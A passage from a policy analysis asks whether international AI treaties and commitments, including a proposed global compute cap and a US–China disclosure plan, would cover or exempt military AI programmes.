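If the agency accepted domestic laws that exempt defence, the treaty would not restrict military programmes. The agency could instead insist that those laws cover defence laboratories, but the United States, which has the leading military programmes, would be the hardest country to pressure. The threat of losing imports would have little effect on it because its companies design most of the world's AI chips.

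*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) is closer to the institute's draft. The treaty it proposes would ban developing AI with more than an agreed amount of computing power and commit states to avoiding an AI arms race. That commitment would make little sense if the cap did not also restrain governments. The proposal for a civilian-only organisation, discussed earlier, is the clearest example of a plan that deliberately excludes military systems.

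The institute's plan does not specify whether its early stages cover military systems. Before any binding limits, the United States and China would tell each other every year, in confidence, what their "high-consequence AI systems" can do, what hardware they use and where the data centres are, and would give notice of major training runs. The plan's stated purpose is to keep either side from mistaking rapid progress in AI for preparations to attack, and disclosures that left out military systems would do little to prevent that. But governments are most likely to try these early stages first, and they could begin with commercial systems alone.

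### How far the texts support inheritance

None of the commitments made since 2023 is known to repeat the exemption in the AI Act or the Council of Europe's convention. This is not strong evidence that future agreements will omit it, because the commitments impose no binding duties on governments. As with Japan's AI law, governments have had no reason to seek an exemption from promises that they can interpret freely or that only companies made.

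The commitments could also be explained by states protecting their military programmes through their choice of what to negotiate. The accord places safety duties on companies. Trump and Xi reportedly discussed how armies use AI. Governments are among the signatories of the Paris Call, but it sets no agreed limit on risk. None of these restricts the models a government may train for itself, so a defence laboratory is as free as it would be under an explicit exemption.

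These texts are not all separate evidence, however, because the Trump administration was behind both the accord and the understanding with Xi. Its dislike of regulation may explain their weakness better than any concern for military secrecy. All the texts from 2026 are also only a few months old.

The draft treaties show that lawyers could write a ban that covers armed forces and makes some allowance for military secrets in its inspection rules. They are much weaker evidence of what governments would accept. The institute has no army or intelligence service to protect, and it concedes that the political will for its treaty does not exist. Even so, it gave the United States and China vetoes over inspections and offered lighter monitoring for sensitive sites. Its researchers evidently expected the strongest resistance on these points, and real negotiators would probably ask for more concessions.
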